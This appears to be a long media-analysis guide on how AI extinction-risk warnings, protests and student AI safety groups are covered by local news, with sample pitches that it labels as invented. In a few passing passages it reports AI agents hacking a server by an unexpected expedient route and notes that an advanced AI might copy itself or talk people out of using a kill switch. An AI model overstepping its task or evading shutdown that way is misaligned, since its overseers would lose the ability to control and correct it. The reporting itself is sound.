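An op-ed has room for a full argument, so an editor will want to know why this author should make it. Kyler runs the Center for a Sustainable Coast, an environmental group on the Georgia coast, which made him a plausible local author on AI's energy use. In his op-ed, he also warned of biological weapons spread by "rogue AI actions" and sent readers to a petition by PauseAI US, an American organisation separate from PauseAI. PauseAI encourages its groups to approach environmental organisations, whose members it thinks are already used to the idea of a threat to human survival. Kyler's article is the kind of result PauseAI hopes for, whether or not anyone approached him.

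An author without a relevant job can draw authority from the news event the piece responds to. Engstrom (2025) opened *Time To Put The Brakes On AI*, a commentary in a local newspaper in western New York, with a warning from 50 attorneys general. She listed their concerns, which included employment, elections, surveillance and the sexual predation of children, but not loss of control. An author who relies on officials' authority has to start with their concerns, and may have few words left for anything else.

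### Press releases and protests

Groups often send a press release when a media advisory would do. According to Anthropocene Alliance's *Press Release Guide* (2025), written for grassroots groups, a press release has enough facts and background for a journalist to write the story from it, while a media advisory is a short invitation to an event, with little more than who, what, when and where. A newspaper that can't spare a reporter may still use the release, but a television station mostly needs to know where to send a camera.

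In its protest guide, PauseAI tells organisers to pick a date and place that suit the message, such as a company's headquarters, and to make one clear request. It advises them to contact journalists 24 to 48 hours beforehand, send them the press release and offer an interview. Signs should have large letters, few words and no swearing, which media often won't publish. Whoever speaks to reporters should have quotes ready. Another PauseAI document, *Core messaging and talking points*, describes the minimum that every spokesperson must be able to explain, including why the current path is dangerous and what the group wants done.

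PauseAI also recommends close-up photographs because they make a protest look more crowded. That may work on social media, but it is poor advice for dealing with reporters, who can count the crowd themselves. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, put the crowd at about two dozen. KTVU in San Francisco still covered the rally, and a sister station in Orlando carried the story too. KTVU first posted it at 6.11 a.m., so somebody had probably told the newsroom in advance. The protesters had also chosen the last day of Dreamforce, a big technology conference, in a week when AI warnings were already in the news.

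Even one protester can attract reporters. In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter began a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices with a folding chair and a chalkboard. In *Inside the AI resistance*, Morgan (2026) found that *Business Insider*, *Futurism* and *The Verge* had covered his strike and a parallel one in London, although neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind responded. PauseAI doesn't allow direct action, so its groups can't use such tactics. Drastic protests also tend to draw attention to the tactics themselves. In *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, a report for a San Francisco news site, Pho (2026) focused on the movement's tactics and asked why people who fear an apocalypse are so reluctant to take drastic measures.

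On 20 October 2026, local outlets across the United States covered the same protest, so their reports can be compared with what the organisers wanted. Irreplaceable, a nonprofit launched in August by climate activists, civil rights leaders and national unions, called on students to walk out of class. In *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, its demand was to "Freeze AI Now" and let the public, rather than technology executives, decide the technology's future. It listed 22 partners, including the Women's March, National Nurses United and Stop the AI Race, which campaigns on extinction risk.

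Some outlets relied almost entirely on the organisers. Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) gave the place, the hours, seven participating universities and the organisers' argument, which is roughly what a good advisory contains, and quoted nobody else. FOX 5 DC's *Howard University students to walk out Tuesday demanding data center development freeze* credited Irreplaceable as its source, but its headline changed the organisers' demand. They wanted a freeze on AI development, which would stop companies from building more capable systems. A freeze on data centres is a different policy that would also affect ordinary computing.

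Reporters at the walkouts heard about whatever worried the people there. A viewer might not have guessed that Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026), WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout* and Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins* describe parts of the same national protest.

| Outlet | Whom it quoted | Main concerns in the report |
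|---|---|---|
| Boston 25 News, after the event | A student, an organiser and a teachers' union president | Jobs, privacy, safety, technology in schools |
| FOX 5 DC | Nobody | Data centres, a share of the benefits, catastrophic risks |
| WTXL | A student | Surveillance, hiring by AI |
| Denver7 | Two organisers | Cheating, the environment, coding jobs, data centres |

None of these reports mentions superintelligence or extinction, and the closest term any of them uses is "catastrophic risks". This is mostly not the stations' fault, because Irreplaceable had built a coalition of groups with other priorities, and its protesters talked about those. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reported about two dozen protesters outside OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, and one of their signs read "Water For People, Not Data Centers".

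When a protest has one message and a speaker who states it plainly, reporters have little else to report. That March, nearly 200 people gathered outside Anthropic in San Francisco to demand that it commit to a pause. Michaël Trazzi, an organiser with Stop the AI Race who had taken part in the London hunger strike, told local reporters that AI able to improve itself could lead to human extinction. Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself* repeated the quote.

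But a broader coalition may bring a bigger crowd. According to Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*, about 300 people joined a march in London in early 2026 organised by PauseAI and Pull the Plug, a new group with wider concerns. PauseAI's protest the summer before drew a few dozen. This is only one comparison, and public interest in AI had grown between the two events.

### A student club on public television

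PBS Wisconsin's *Here & Now* included the Wisconsin AI Safety Initiative, a student club at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, in a segment by the student journalist Jane McCauley. The segment is about how professors and students are adapting to chatbots, and the club appears at the end. The presenter says generative AI became part of everyday life over the last year, so the segment probably aired in late 2023.

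Yonatan Mintz, an engineering professor, speaks first. He says the term "artificial intelligence" sounds scary and brings to mind HAL 9000 (the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*) and Terminators, which he calls "crazy stuff". He then describes today's programs as capable tools with limitations and explains how ChatGPT helps people who, like him, speak English as a second language. Nate Jung, a writing teacher who wants his students to make informed choices about using AI, speaks next. McCauley turns to Ben Hayum, the senior who founded the club, only after both of them have spoken.

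Viewers hear about 100 words from Hayum in five clips. He recalls that he and some friends decided AI was "a really big deal". He wanted a group that would bring students into the field every year and raise awareness of its problems. McCauley adds in narration that members discuss how AI could help with climate change and global health, and also discuss its dangers. "One is obviously the whole risk of misinformation," Hayum says. McCauley names bias and personal targeting as others, and Hayum describes how someone could tailor misinformation to a person's preferences and biases. In his last clip, he tells viewers to "buckle up".

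Hayum's description of the club's purpose doesn't quite match the risks shown in the segment. He talks about a "really important field" that needs new people every year, but the segment presents that field as mostly about misinformation. The only hint of loss of control is Mintz's joke about killer machines, long before Hayum appears. A viewer could reasonably conclude that the club exists to help people spot fake news.

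The broadcast doesn't show whether Hayum or McCauley chose which risks to cover, and the uncut interview isn't public. Hayum's "one is obviously" suggests that he listed several risks, and McCauley may have cut the rest. It's also possible that he chose familiar dangers for a general audience, or that she asked only about those.

The segment still helped the club. It gave the club's name to a statewide audience, showed its founder as thoughtful and friendly, and may have brought in members. It did much less to explain what worries people in the field, and a longer programme is better for that. WXXI's *The movement to head off an AI catastrophe* (2026), a discussion on local public television in Rochester, New York, ran for 52 minutes, and even its short summary mentions "existential risk" as well as jobs. A group that wants to explain an unfamiliar argument should probably approach a talk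 show before a news bulletin.

### The university press office

University press offices publicize work that reflects well on the university, so a student group can get friendly coverage from them quite easily. In April 2026, Georgia Tech published an article on its AI Safety Initiative, which had a ten-member board and more than 70 students in its fellowship each semester. Members had published 13 papers at top conferences over two years. The article lists former members' employers, including Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, and quotes an associate dean who credits the group with putting Georgia Tech "at the forefront" of the conversation about responsible AI.

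Students got much more room to explain themselves than Hayum did. Yixiong Hao, a co-director, said that the gap between what AI systems can do and what people understand about them is growing, and that companies have little incentive to close it. That is a fair short account of why people work on AI safety. But the article doesn't mention extinction, quote a critic or name a funder. It also assures readers that the group wants to develop AI responsibly "rather than avoiding it".

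Such an article is weak evidence about a group because it contains no criticism, but it gives a local reporter names, numbers and people to call in one place. A student group that has published research or testified to officials should offer the story to the press office first, then include a link to the article in its pitch to the reporter, who may ask questions the press office didn't.

### When the funding becomes the story

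Reporters will ask student groups who funds them. Nitasha Tiku's 2023 report for *The Washington Post*, which the Anchorage Daily News also carried, was mainly about the money behind AI safety clubs on about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe. She reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation started by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had spent nearly half a billion dollars on preparing people to work against rogue AI. The foundation's university fellowship offered student leaders as much as $80,000 a year, another $14,500 for health insurance and up to $100,000 for group expenses.

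Much of the report follows Gabriel Mukobi, who helped set up a group at Stanford. Tiku found him patient and more measured in conversation than in his emails. The passages that make the group look calculating come from his own writing. In a blog post announcing the group, he compared recruitment to a tree, with a broad group of students as the soil and the most promising ones moving up the trunk. He also planned to "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors" because of the risk to the group's reputation. An email to student mailing lists promised free boba tea and warned of human extinction, but didn't mention effective altruism, the movement that had led him to the subject.

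None of this was secret, and there is nothing sinister about a club recruiting members with free tea. Next to an $80,000 fellowship, though, the recruiting looked like part of a campaign. Student organisers often write public blog posts for people who already agree with them, and forget that reporters can read the posts too and quote them without any agreement about attribution.

The figures were accurate but easy to misread. An employee of the foundation later accepted the half-billion figure as roughly its total spending in the area over eight years, but said that less than 5% had gone to student groups, courses and similar projects. The $80,000 was a full-time rate for someone who took a year off to organise in an expensive city, and most grants were much smaller. One American group's typical budget was about $7,500, with $3,000 for a retreat, $2,800 for food, $1,500 for books and $200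 for online services. Tiku had written "as much as" and "up to", but readers remember the maximum, and nobody in the article gave them a typical amount.

Smaller numbers would not have answered the critics either. Timnit Gebru, who formerly helped lead Google's AI ethics work, told Tiku that the conversation had been "hijacked", and she and others argued that the movement drew attention away from harms such as racist mortgage algorithms. Open Philanthropy's spokesman replied that both kinds of problem come from AI systems that don't behave as their programmers intended. Still, there is real reason for concern if a donor's priorities decide which student groups can afford food and books, even when the amounts are small.

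A group can keep a reporter from treating its funding as a discovery by disclosing it first. PauseAI announced that it had received money from the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the 2025 statement on superintelligence, in a post that also advertised four paid jobs. Elsewhere, PauseAI has put its total resources since 2023 at $600,000. Disclosure matters for accuracy as well as trust, because a reporter who quotes both organisations might otherwise present them as independent voices.

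A student who gets the question could answer like this:

> "Yes. The Alder Fund, which is worried about AI risk, gave us $7,500 this year, mostly for a retreat, food and books. None of us gets a salary. We don't need the fund's approval for what we say, but it chose us because it likes our views. The budget is on our website."

The fund and the club are invented, and a real club's answer would have to be true in every sentence. The answer starts with "yes" because a delayed answer sounds evasive. It gives the actual amount before anyone can quote a maximum, and says what the money bought. In the fourth sentence, the student concedes the critics' best point, that funders choose which views get support. If an organiser does receive a salary, the third sentence should state it. The student should also find out beforehand whether the funder has ties to an AI company. Tiku reported that the wife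 and brother-in-law of Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive had co-founded Anthropic.

Newspapers expect the same openness from letter writers. One of the three Los Angeles letters came from a father who urged young people to learn to use AI and ignore both hype and fear. Below it, the *Times* noted that he runs a company that makes AI-powered delivery robots. A volunteer with a paid position at a campaign group should mention that job when sending in a letter.

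### Pitching a local story

The easiest local stories to report are about decisions by local institutions. In New Haven, an arts school used AI to make a poster of a student, and he objected. According to WSHU's *New Haven students walk out over AI* (2026), nearly 200 students walked out. The reporter could interview two students, use footage from a local arts paper, and ask school officials for comment, though they gave none. On the day of the national walkout, a few dozen students marched at San Diego State University. KPBS's *SDSU students call on university system to cancel contract with OpenAI* (2026) reported that the California State University system had signed a $17 million contract without competitive bids and later renewed it for $39 million. The system had been cutting jobs in a budget crisis, but a spokeswoman defended the deal.

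In both cases a reporter could explain the dispute without explaining superintelligence. That is convenient for the newsroom but awkward for an AI safety group, which has to find a local decision that really bears on its concerns. A university's contract with an AI company can, because the university can ask how the company tests its systems. Here is a pitch for such a story, sent on a Tuesday by the same invented club:

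> **Subject:** Students to question AI contract before Thursday's regents' vote
>
> Hi Carol,
>
> Your March story on the library cuts mentioned the university's $2 million chatbot contract. The regents vote on renewing it this Thursday.
>
> About 15 of us from the campus AI safety club will be outside Miller Hall at 12.30 that day with a giant blank test report. We want the university to publish whatever safety testing it required from the company.
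>
> We're asking because AI companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at nearly everything, and nobody has shown how to keep those under control. Professor Wendt in computer science thinks this worry is overblown, and he's happy to tell you why.
>
> Joanne Pruitt, a third-year nursing student, can talk at 555-0142 until 6 today or in person at the event.
>
> The Alder Fund, which supports AI safety work, gave our club $7,500 this year. The budget is on our website.

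The subject line contains the news peg because Carol may not open the email otherwise. The first sentence shows that the club has read her work and connects the idea to something her editor has already published. The vote gives her a reason to run the story this week, and a Tuesday email leaves her two days to arrange it.

The next paragraph works as a media advisory. It gives an honest number, because Carol will count, and offers a photographer something better to shoot than people standing on steps. The request is small enough for the university to answer by Thursday, so Carol will have a second side to report. If the request were for the regents to stop the AI race, nobody local could respond.

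Carol needs the paragraph about control to understand what the club is really worried about. Without it, she might write a story about procurement, then find the club's website and feel tricked. It also means she doesn't have to find a critic herself, though the club must ask Professor Wendt before offering him. Joanne's year and subject show that the club isn't only for programmers, and Carol can see from her deadline when to call. The funding comes last because it isn't the news, but it is in the first email so that nobody can reveal it later.

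Joanne should have an answer ready in case a reporter asks whether AI is going to kill everyone. The pitch doesn't mention extinction, and Carol's story may not either, but a reporter who reads the paragraph about control may well ask.

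## Whom did local stations interview when the extinction warnings of September 2026 broke?

In September 2026, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone, local stations in San Diego, Michigan, Milwaukee, Boston and Seattle each interviewed a professor at a nearby university. None of the stations described its guest as a specialist in keeping advanced AI under control, the subject of the warning.

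### What Coxon and Hubinger wrote

Jacob Coxon, 27, announced his resignation on 8 September in a series of posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reprinted the posts.

Coxon accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He expected that AI systems could soon "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources". In his most quoted sentence, he wrote that "the people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all", and he gave the end of the decade as the date. He added that many executives tone this down for the press and admit their fear in private. He was hopeful that American companies could agree to slow down, but thought that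 preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

He gave no probability, and he didn't explain how AI would get from hacking and acquiring resources to killing everybody. His claim about his colleagues is also hard to check because it rests partly on private conversations. He weakened it a little by writing that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". If that is right, some of the people building AI don't share the belief he attributed to them.

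Coxon later told Axios, a news site, that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and had not seen it compromise safety to beat a competitor. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up his equity*, he feared what the pressure to win would do in the future. He had left before any of his shares vested, so he had no financial stake in making the company's technology sound powerful.

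Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on alignment (getting AI systems to act on human intentions and values), replied that Coxon was correct. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but it did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. He then clarified, "I think the risk from present models is low." He was worried about a superintelligence that would arise once AI systems were improving themselves.

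Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) credits Hubinger's reply with making the story far bigger. He still worked at the company, and he had given a number.

The two men's claims are easy to confuse. Coxon reported what his colleagues thought could happen by about 2030, while Hubinger gave his own estimate of the chance that it will happen by 2036. Neither wrote that the chatbots people use today could wipe out humanity. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* was unusually careful to state that the figure was Hubinger's personal view, that Anthropic had not officially adopted it, and that he considered today's models low-risk.

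### How the warning changed on its way to local listeners

CBS News covered the story on 9 September in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. The article quoted Hubinger's estimate in his own words, including "personally", but the headline left that word out and attached the number to "could". Read literally, a 10% chance that AI *could* kill everyone means it probably can't. Hubinger thinks it could, and puts the chance that it will at over 10%. Most readers would have guessed what he meant, but CBS News repeated the loose phrase in a later explainer on superintelligence, which also omitted "personally" and his remark about present models. The explainer did call superintelligence hypothetical, so a careful reader could still work out that the number wasn't about ChatGPT.

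The Associated Press made the warning milder. PBS NewsHour carried the agency's story, Huamani's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). In ETV Bharat's copy, *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026), Coxon warns that "some" people working on AI believe it could "threaten human life" by the end of the decade. "Some" is weaker than what he wrote but may be more accurate, given his remark about OpenAI. "Threaten human life" is too weak, though, because it also describes dangers that could kill only a few people. The San Francisco station KGO used nearly the same words to describe its video clip *'Gambling with our lives'* (KGO-TV, 2026), so its viewers could have missed that anybody had mentioned extinction.

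Headline writers tended to make Coxon's warning more definite. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026), in *Fortune*, presented his colleagues' belief as his own claim. The change is small, since he plainly shares the worry, but he hadn't given a date of his own. *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036* (Leong, 2026) attributed Hubinger's timescale to Coxon and called him a safety researcher, which is Hubinger's job. Coxon had helped to make models more capable. Some readers will find his wish to slow down more striking for that reason, but it also means that he wasn't speaking as a specialist in safety.

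*Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026), published by the San Francisco news site SFist, did report that Hubinger considered current risks low. But it gave his "more than 10%" as "10%", and its summary added "without proper safeguards", a condition Hubinger had not set. His estimate presumably allows for the possibility that safeguards will work, so his figure for a world without them would be higher.

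NPR, which supplies programmes to hundreds of local public radio stations, broadcast a careful report the day after the resignation. Huo (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns amid AI safety concerns*, read Coxon's sentence about his colleagues word for word and told listeners, "we're not there yet." The summary that Iowa Public Radio posted with the report made a stronger claim, that Coxon had warned the industry was designing tools "that humans will soon lose control of". The report had presented this loss of control as a possibility.

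Three local interviews then each introduced the same event differently. In *Could AI really lead to the end of humanity?*, on KPBS in San Diego, Hindman described a former researcher's warning that AI could kill humanity by the end of the decade. Like *Fortune*, she attributed the belief to him, but she kept "could" and the date.

Kokal of WUWM in Milwaukee wrote in *'AI doomers' and which risks they choose to highlight* that the researcher had said "the company's AI model could pose a threat to humanity". Coxon was writing about systems that two companies were racing to build, but the WUWM version is about one existing product, the reading Hubinger had tried to prevent.

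The largest change to Coxon's warning came on WEMU, which serves the Ann Arbor area of Michigan. In *W.K. Kellogg Professor at University of Michigan says AI threat to humanity is legitimate*, MacGregor told listeners that an Anthropic researcher had "declared human extinction imminent". Coxon had said that other people thought extinction could happen several years from now. MacGregor made it sound almost certain and immediate, and presented it as his own view. She was more accurate later, when she quoted him as saying that AI could "kill us all", though she seemed unsure for a moment whether he had worked at Google DeepMind. Her guest then recalled Coxon saying that every leader at Anthropic was afraid, when Coxon had written that many executives were.

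MacGregor had the right wording available, since WEMU's page for the interview links to the NPR story in which Huo quotes the posts exactly. She was probably summarising from memory on the way to her first question, as most people do when they talk. A presenter can avoid the problem by reading out the original sentence, which takes about six seconds.

### Three professors on public radio

| Station | Guest's field | Opening question | Position on extinction |
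|---|---|---|---|
| KPBS (Hindman) | Stuart Geiger, UC San Diego: AI and data ethics | "What do you make about these dire predictions about AI?" | Can't rule it out, but numerical predictions may be "a science fiction story" |
| WEMU (MacGregor) | Kentaro Toyama, University of Michigan: computing and global development | "What are your thoughts about the legitimacy of this concern?" | Catastrophe is possible soon; killing everyone would be very difficult |
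| WUWM (Kokal) | Linnea Laestadius, UW-Milwaukee: public health | How the warnings sounded to her as a public health researcher | Undecided between real danger and hype |

All three opening questions ask for the guest's reaction. They are easy to answer, and they let the guest judge the warning before anyone has explained it.

Hindman soon asked Geiger, when a researcher says that AI could kill all humans, "what specific chain of events are they actually even imagining?" Geiger replied that it was hard to tell because these researchers often aren't very specific, which is a fair complaint about Coxon's posts. He added that they sometimes imagine something like Skynet, the military computer network in the *Terminator* films, gaining "some sort of consciousness".

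The usual argument doesn't need a conscious machine, since the reasons Bostrom gives for an AI to resist shutdown also apply to a system without any inner life. Tom's Guide's *How AI 'Could kill us all'*, written for worried chatbot users in the same week, lists this first among its main points. Geiger correctly added that the scenarios depend on AI becoming superhuman, which is the part sceptics have most reason to doubt. But a KPBS listener who thought Skynet was the whole theory had good reason to dismiss it, and Coxon's colleagues would also have found that theory silly.

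Geiger was much better on his own subject. He had helped write a paper on what AI companies could learn from industrial disasters, including Chernobyl, the *Challenger* space shuttle and the Boeing 737 Max. He said there was often a technical fault, but it led to disaster because the organisation had grown used to ignoring warning signs. He thought the engineers who were speaking out had noticed the same culture in their own companies. When OpenAI complained that its agents had gone rogue and hacked Hugging Face, he compared the company to someone who lets a rabid dog off the leash in a dog park and then denies responsibility. This is a strong argument for regulation, which he supports, and it doesn't depend on anyone's view of extinction.

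He also called for kill switches, pointing out that factories have had them since the 1800s and that every computer needs electricity. But a system smart enough to be a threat might copy itself elsewhere or talk people out of pressing the switch. Hindman then asked why the software industry has so few rules.

Toyama, the WEMU guest, had done AI research at Microsoft and took the warning most seriously. He guessed that AI could probably already cause a disaster affecting tens or hundreds of thousands of people, and that one affecting billions might be "years, maybe even months away".

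She then asked how advanced AI could lead to human extinction. Toyama called extinction "a pretty strong possibility", though a fairly distant one, and turned to smaller disasters. AI could attack anything connected to the internet, such as air traffic control, water supplies or the power grid. If a city lost power for a week, patients who depend on medical devices would die, sanitation would fail, food would rot, card payments would stop working, and eventually there would be unrest. Such an outage is easy to picture and would be terrible, but nearly everyone in the city would survive it.

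When MacGregor asked whether AI might end humanity by accident, Toyama suggested nuclear war but immediately gave reasons to doubt it: the weapons aren't connected to the internet, and launching them involves many people. He expected smaller disasters to come first and hoped they would frighten people into acting. A team at RAND, an American research institute, came to a similar view after trying to find a way for AI to kill everyone using nuclear war, disease or climate change. One member wrote in Scientific American that extinction would be very hard to cause but not quite impossible, and that nuclear weapons wouldn't cause it. The team didn't examine whether AI would try to kill everyone.

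Toyama's answers are consistent, because a disaster that harms billions of people can still leave billions alive. But on the radio, "months away" is easier to remember than the difference between billions of people and everyone.

WEMU's listeners heard the main argument about control in answer to a different question. MacGregor had asked about OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's remark that the world should trust AI scientists to do the right thing. Toyama replied that good intentions don't help much if the technology is smarter than the people in charge of it. He said nobody expects chimpanzees to control humans, and asked why humans would be able to control a much smarter AI. This would have been a good answer to her question about extinction if he had also explained why such a system might harm anyone.

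Kokal, who covers education for WUWM, published a shorter interview, edited for length. Laestadius told her that the warnings weren't new, and divided the dangers into people using AI to do harm, for instance with biological weapons, and systems that don't do what their makers want. She illustrated the second danger with the summer's hacking, in which an AI took the most expedient route to finishing its task and the company hadn't expected it. Her account of misalignment is clear and accurate, but the interview doesn't discuss extinction or explain why anyone thinks that a system that breaks into a server might one day kill people.

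Laestadius was the only one of the three to say, "It's very hard as an outsider to judge any of this." That is probably the most useful sentence in the interview for a listener deciding how much weight to give her opinion.

### Two commercial stations

WBZ in Boston interviewed Rebecca Kleinberger of Northeastern University, who studies how people experience and interact with AI. In the short report *Boston professor says former Anthropic researcher's warning about AI needs to be taken seriously*, Callahan quoted her as saying that people should listen when those who build the systems raise concerns. Kleinberger then talked about AI voices, which can fake a person's identity and may affect how people's brains adapt. The report presented the danger as serious and ended with a member of Congress describing her bill for a "government pause button", but it did not explain what the danger was.

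Callahan also joined two of Coxon's sentences without marking that two others between them had been cut. The quote kept its meaning, but Boston readers didn't see his claim that executives are more frightened than they admit.

Chirag Shah, who studies AI and ethics at the University of Washington, took the opposite view in FOX 13 Seattle's *UW professor says real risk of artificial intelligence may already be here*. He called the idea of AI killing everyone "a very far-fetched scenario" and, like Geiger and Laestadius, said that harms already under way deserved more attention. Yet he explained loss of control better than Kleinberger did. He studies agents that fill in forms, shop and open accounts on a person's behalf. He said they might do the right thing 95% of the time, and that nobody can tell when the other 5% will come. The percentages seem illustrative, but they give viewers some idea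 of why it is risky to give such a system more power.

A viewer in Boston heard that the warning was serious and a viewer in Seattle heard that it was far-fetched because the stations had called different people. No new evidence had turned up between the two broadcasts.

Five interviews can't show what is typical of American local news. All five left a transcript or an article online, which many broadcasts don't, and a station that makes the effort to find a professor may be more interested in the subject than most. Many outlets interviewed nobody. MPR News, a Minnesota public broadcaster, ran the AP's story as *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), and CBS's Detroit station posted a national CBS News feature, *Will artificial intelligence really kill us all?*

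### What a network report can do

A year before Coxon resigned, NPR sent a correspondent to San Francisco and Berkeley to ask the same question. Kaste (2025) interviewed six people for one radio report, *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*. Stations in Alabama, Connecticut, New York and New Hampshire carried it, as did KPBS, long before Hindman called Geiger.

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was the best-informed of the six. NPR had first visited the institute in 2011. Soares had spent about ten years trying to find a way to make AI go well, then gave up and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* instead. Kaste explained in a sentence or two how AI that helps to improve AI could come to treat humans as obstacles to remove. None of the five local guests went through those steps in order.

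Kaste also included people who would never appear in a ten-minute studio interview. James Miller, an economist at Smith College, had put off a risky operation on a potentially fatal brain condition because he expected superhuman AI either to end civilisation within a few years or, if he was very lucky, to offer him a safer treatment. The founder of an app that swipes through dating profiles put the chance of doom at around 50% and smiled, because he thought nobody could do anything about it. Building a dating app doesn't qualify him to estimate that probability. These stories show that some people sincerely believe AI could end civilisation, but they aren't evidence for that belief.

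In his national radio report, Kaste mentioned critics who think that current training methods can't reach even human-level intelligence, and others who think the warnings amount to advertising, but he interviewed none of them. Listeners heard doubts directly only from two members of Berkeley's AI safety club, who said they weren't all that focused on doom. One was more worried that students had stopped thinking for themselves.

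Huo's 2026 report had a similar gap. She played a clip of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who said that once AI systems are smart enough and control enough data centres, factories and weapons, "a loss of control incident cannot be recovered from". She then explained step by step how AI improving itself could lead to human extinction. Her explanation is the clearest in any of the September broadcasts discussed here, and nobody in the report disputed it.

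Some stations also copied a mistake. The written introduction to Kaste's report on the Alabama station's site explains alignment as "keeping AI from outsmarting humans". That is wrong, because an AI could be much smarter than people and still share their goals, which is what alignment researchers hope for. Kaste explained it correctly on air. New Hampshire Public Radio published the same sentence, but WSHU, in Connecticut, published a version without it, so NPR probably revised the text and stations kept different versions.

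### Why call a nearby professor?

Local producers had little chance of interviewing Coxon himself. He didn't answer the AP's messages, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI responded to NPR. A local professor will often take the call, is used to explaining things to beginners, and doesn't work for the companies in question. Kokal's guest, Laestadius, even teaches at the university that runs WUWM. A local expert also gives the station something listeners can't get from the network, and KPBS put "San Diego expert" in its headline.

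Distance and money don't fully explain the choice of interviewees, though. NPR could have called almost anyone, and on 13 September it chose Thomas Dekeyser of the University of Southampton in England, who has written a history of people refusing new machines. Rascoe (2026), in *Could AI kill us all?*, asked him about Coxon's claim, which she described as a threat to humanity "within a decade", another mix of Coxon's warning and Hubinger's timescale. Dekeyser was more interested in why a company would tell that story about its own product. When she asked whether there was enough protection against people using AI for biological weapons, he said he didn't know whether AI could yet be used so destructively. Connecticut Public carried the item, with a headline presenting it as a professor's view of whether AI could kill everyone. Two days later NPR covered the subject again in Brumfiel (2026),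 *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat*, whose summary includes the questions "But could it happen? And if so, how?"

An outsider can be the better guest for some questions. Most people who work on alignment chose the field because they were already worried about the danger, and some are paid by the companies they are warning about. Geiger knows more than most of them about why organisations fail, and a sceptic from another department may notice an assumption that everyone in the field has stopped questioning. Expertise in alignment also does not make anyone good at predicting human extinction, since it has never happened and forecasters have no past cases to practise on.

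Problems arise when the guest has to explain the warning as well as judge it. Geiger had to describe a theory he doesn't hold, and he gave the version found in films. Listeners couldn't tell that he was reliable on *Challenger* but much less so on what alignment researchers believe, because the presenter had introduced him as an expert on AI and both subjects count as AI.

A producer could easily fix much of this. The presenter can ask guests at the start which part of the subject they study and which parts they only follow in the news. The station can have somebody who holds the theory explain it. Kokotajlo's clip in Huo's report lasts well under half a minute, so Hindman or MacGregor could have played it and asked the professor what was wrong with it.

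## Where do reports on superintelligence go wrong on definitions, numbers and test results?

Some writers covering superintelligence in September 2026 had the right source but still got details wrong. In the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), the reporter correctly gave Evan Hubinger's estimate of a greater than 10% chance of human extinction within the next decade. The summary at the top of the page changed this to "this decade", which moves the end of the period from 2036 to about 2030.

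An editor could easily miss the difference, and many errors in this subject are about as small. They misstate what a word refers to, what a percentage measures or what happened in a test, but the sentence still reads well.

### One word for several things

Common Dreams reported that Alexandr Wang of Meta warned of a machine "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field". He used "superintelligence" much as researchers and campaigners do, to mean a hypothetical system.

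Wang's employer, Meta, also uses "superintelligence" for a personal AI assistant. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published a letter called *Personal Superintelligence*. He promised everyone an AI that would help them reach their goals and be better friends, and he expected smart glasses to become people's main computers. He also wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight", so he wasn't only naming a product. But an assistant could help someone be a better friend, for example by reminding them of a birthday, without outthinking all of humanity. Wang's division is called Meta Superintelligence Labs, so the word can become associated with even an ordinary Meta chatbot.

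President Trump calls all AI "super intelligence", and an official document now uses his term. On 29 September 2026, he and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement about internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. Companies can apply all of these measures to the AI they already sell.

Someone who knows only the campaigners' definition could see a headline about a "superintelligence accord" and wrongly conclude that the companies have built a superintelligence, or that the government has worked out how to control one. That same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. A reader who had instead learned the word from Trump would think they wanted to outlaw ChatGPT. According to Common Dreams, the bill would prohibit superintelligent systems and pause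 other advanced development only until federal safety rules exist.

The AP's editors avoided the problem by writing "AI" in their headline about the accord. Common Dreams dealt with it in the text, by telling readers that Wang didn't mean Trump's "inane alternative word" for AI. That is clear, but the adjective gives Trump's supporters a reason to stop reading. A neutral version is only slightly longer:

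> Trump and six technology executives signed a voluntary agreement on AI safety on Tuesday. Its title includes "super intelligence", the president's name for AI in general. The term doesn't mean anyone has built a machine smarter than all humans.

A looser use of the word is harder to spot. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* opens with a prediction by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Amodei used "almost" twice and didn't mention a wide margin, so his prediction is closer to human-level AI. An expert who doubts his date may have no view on when superintelligence will follow, or may expect it to follow quickly. The headline could have used his own terms:

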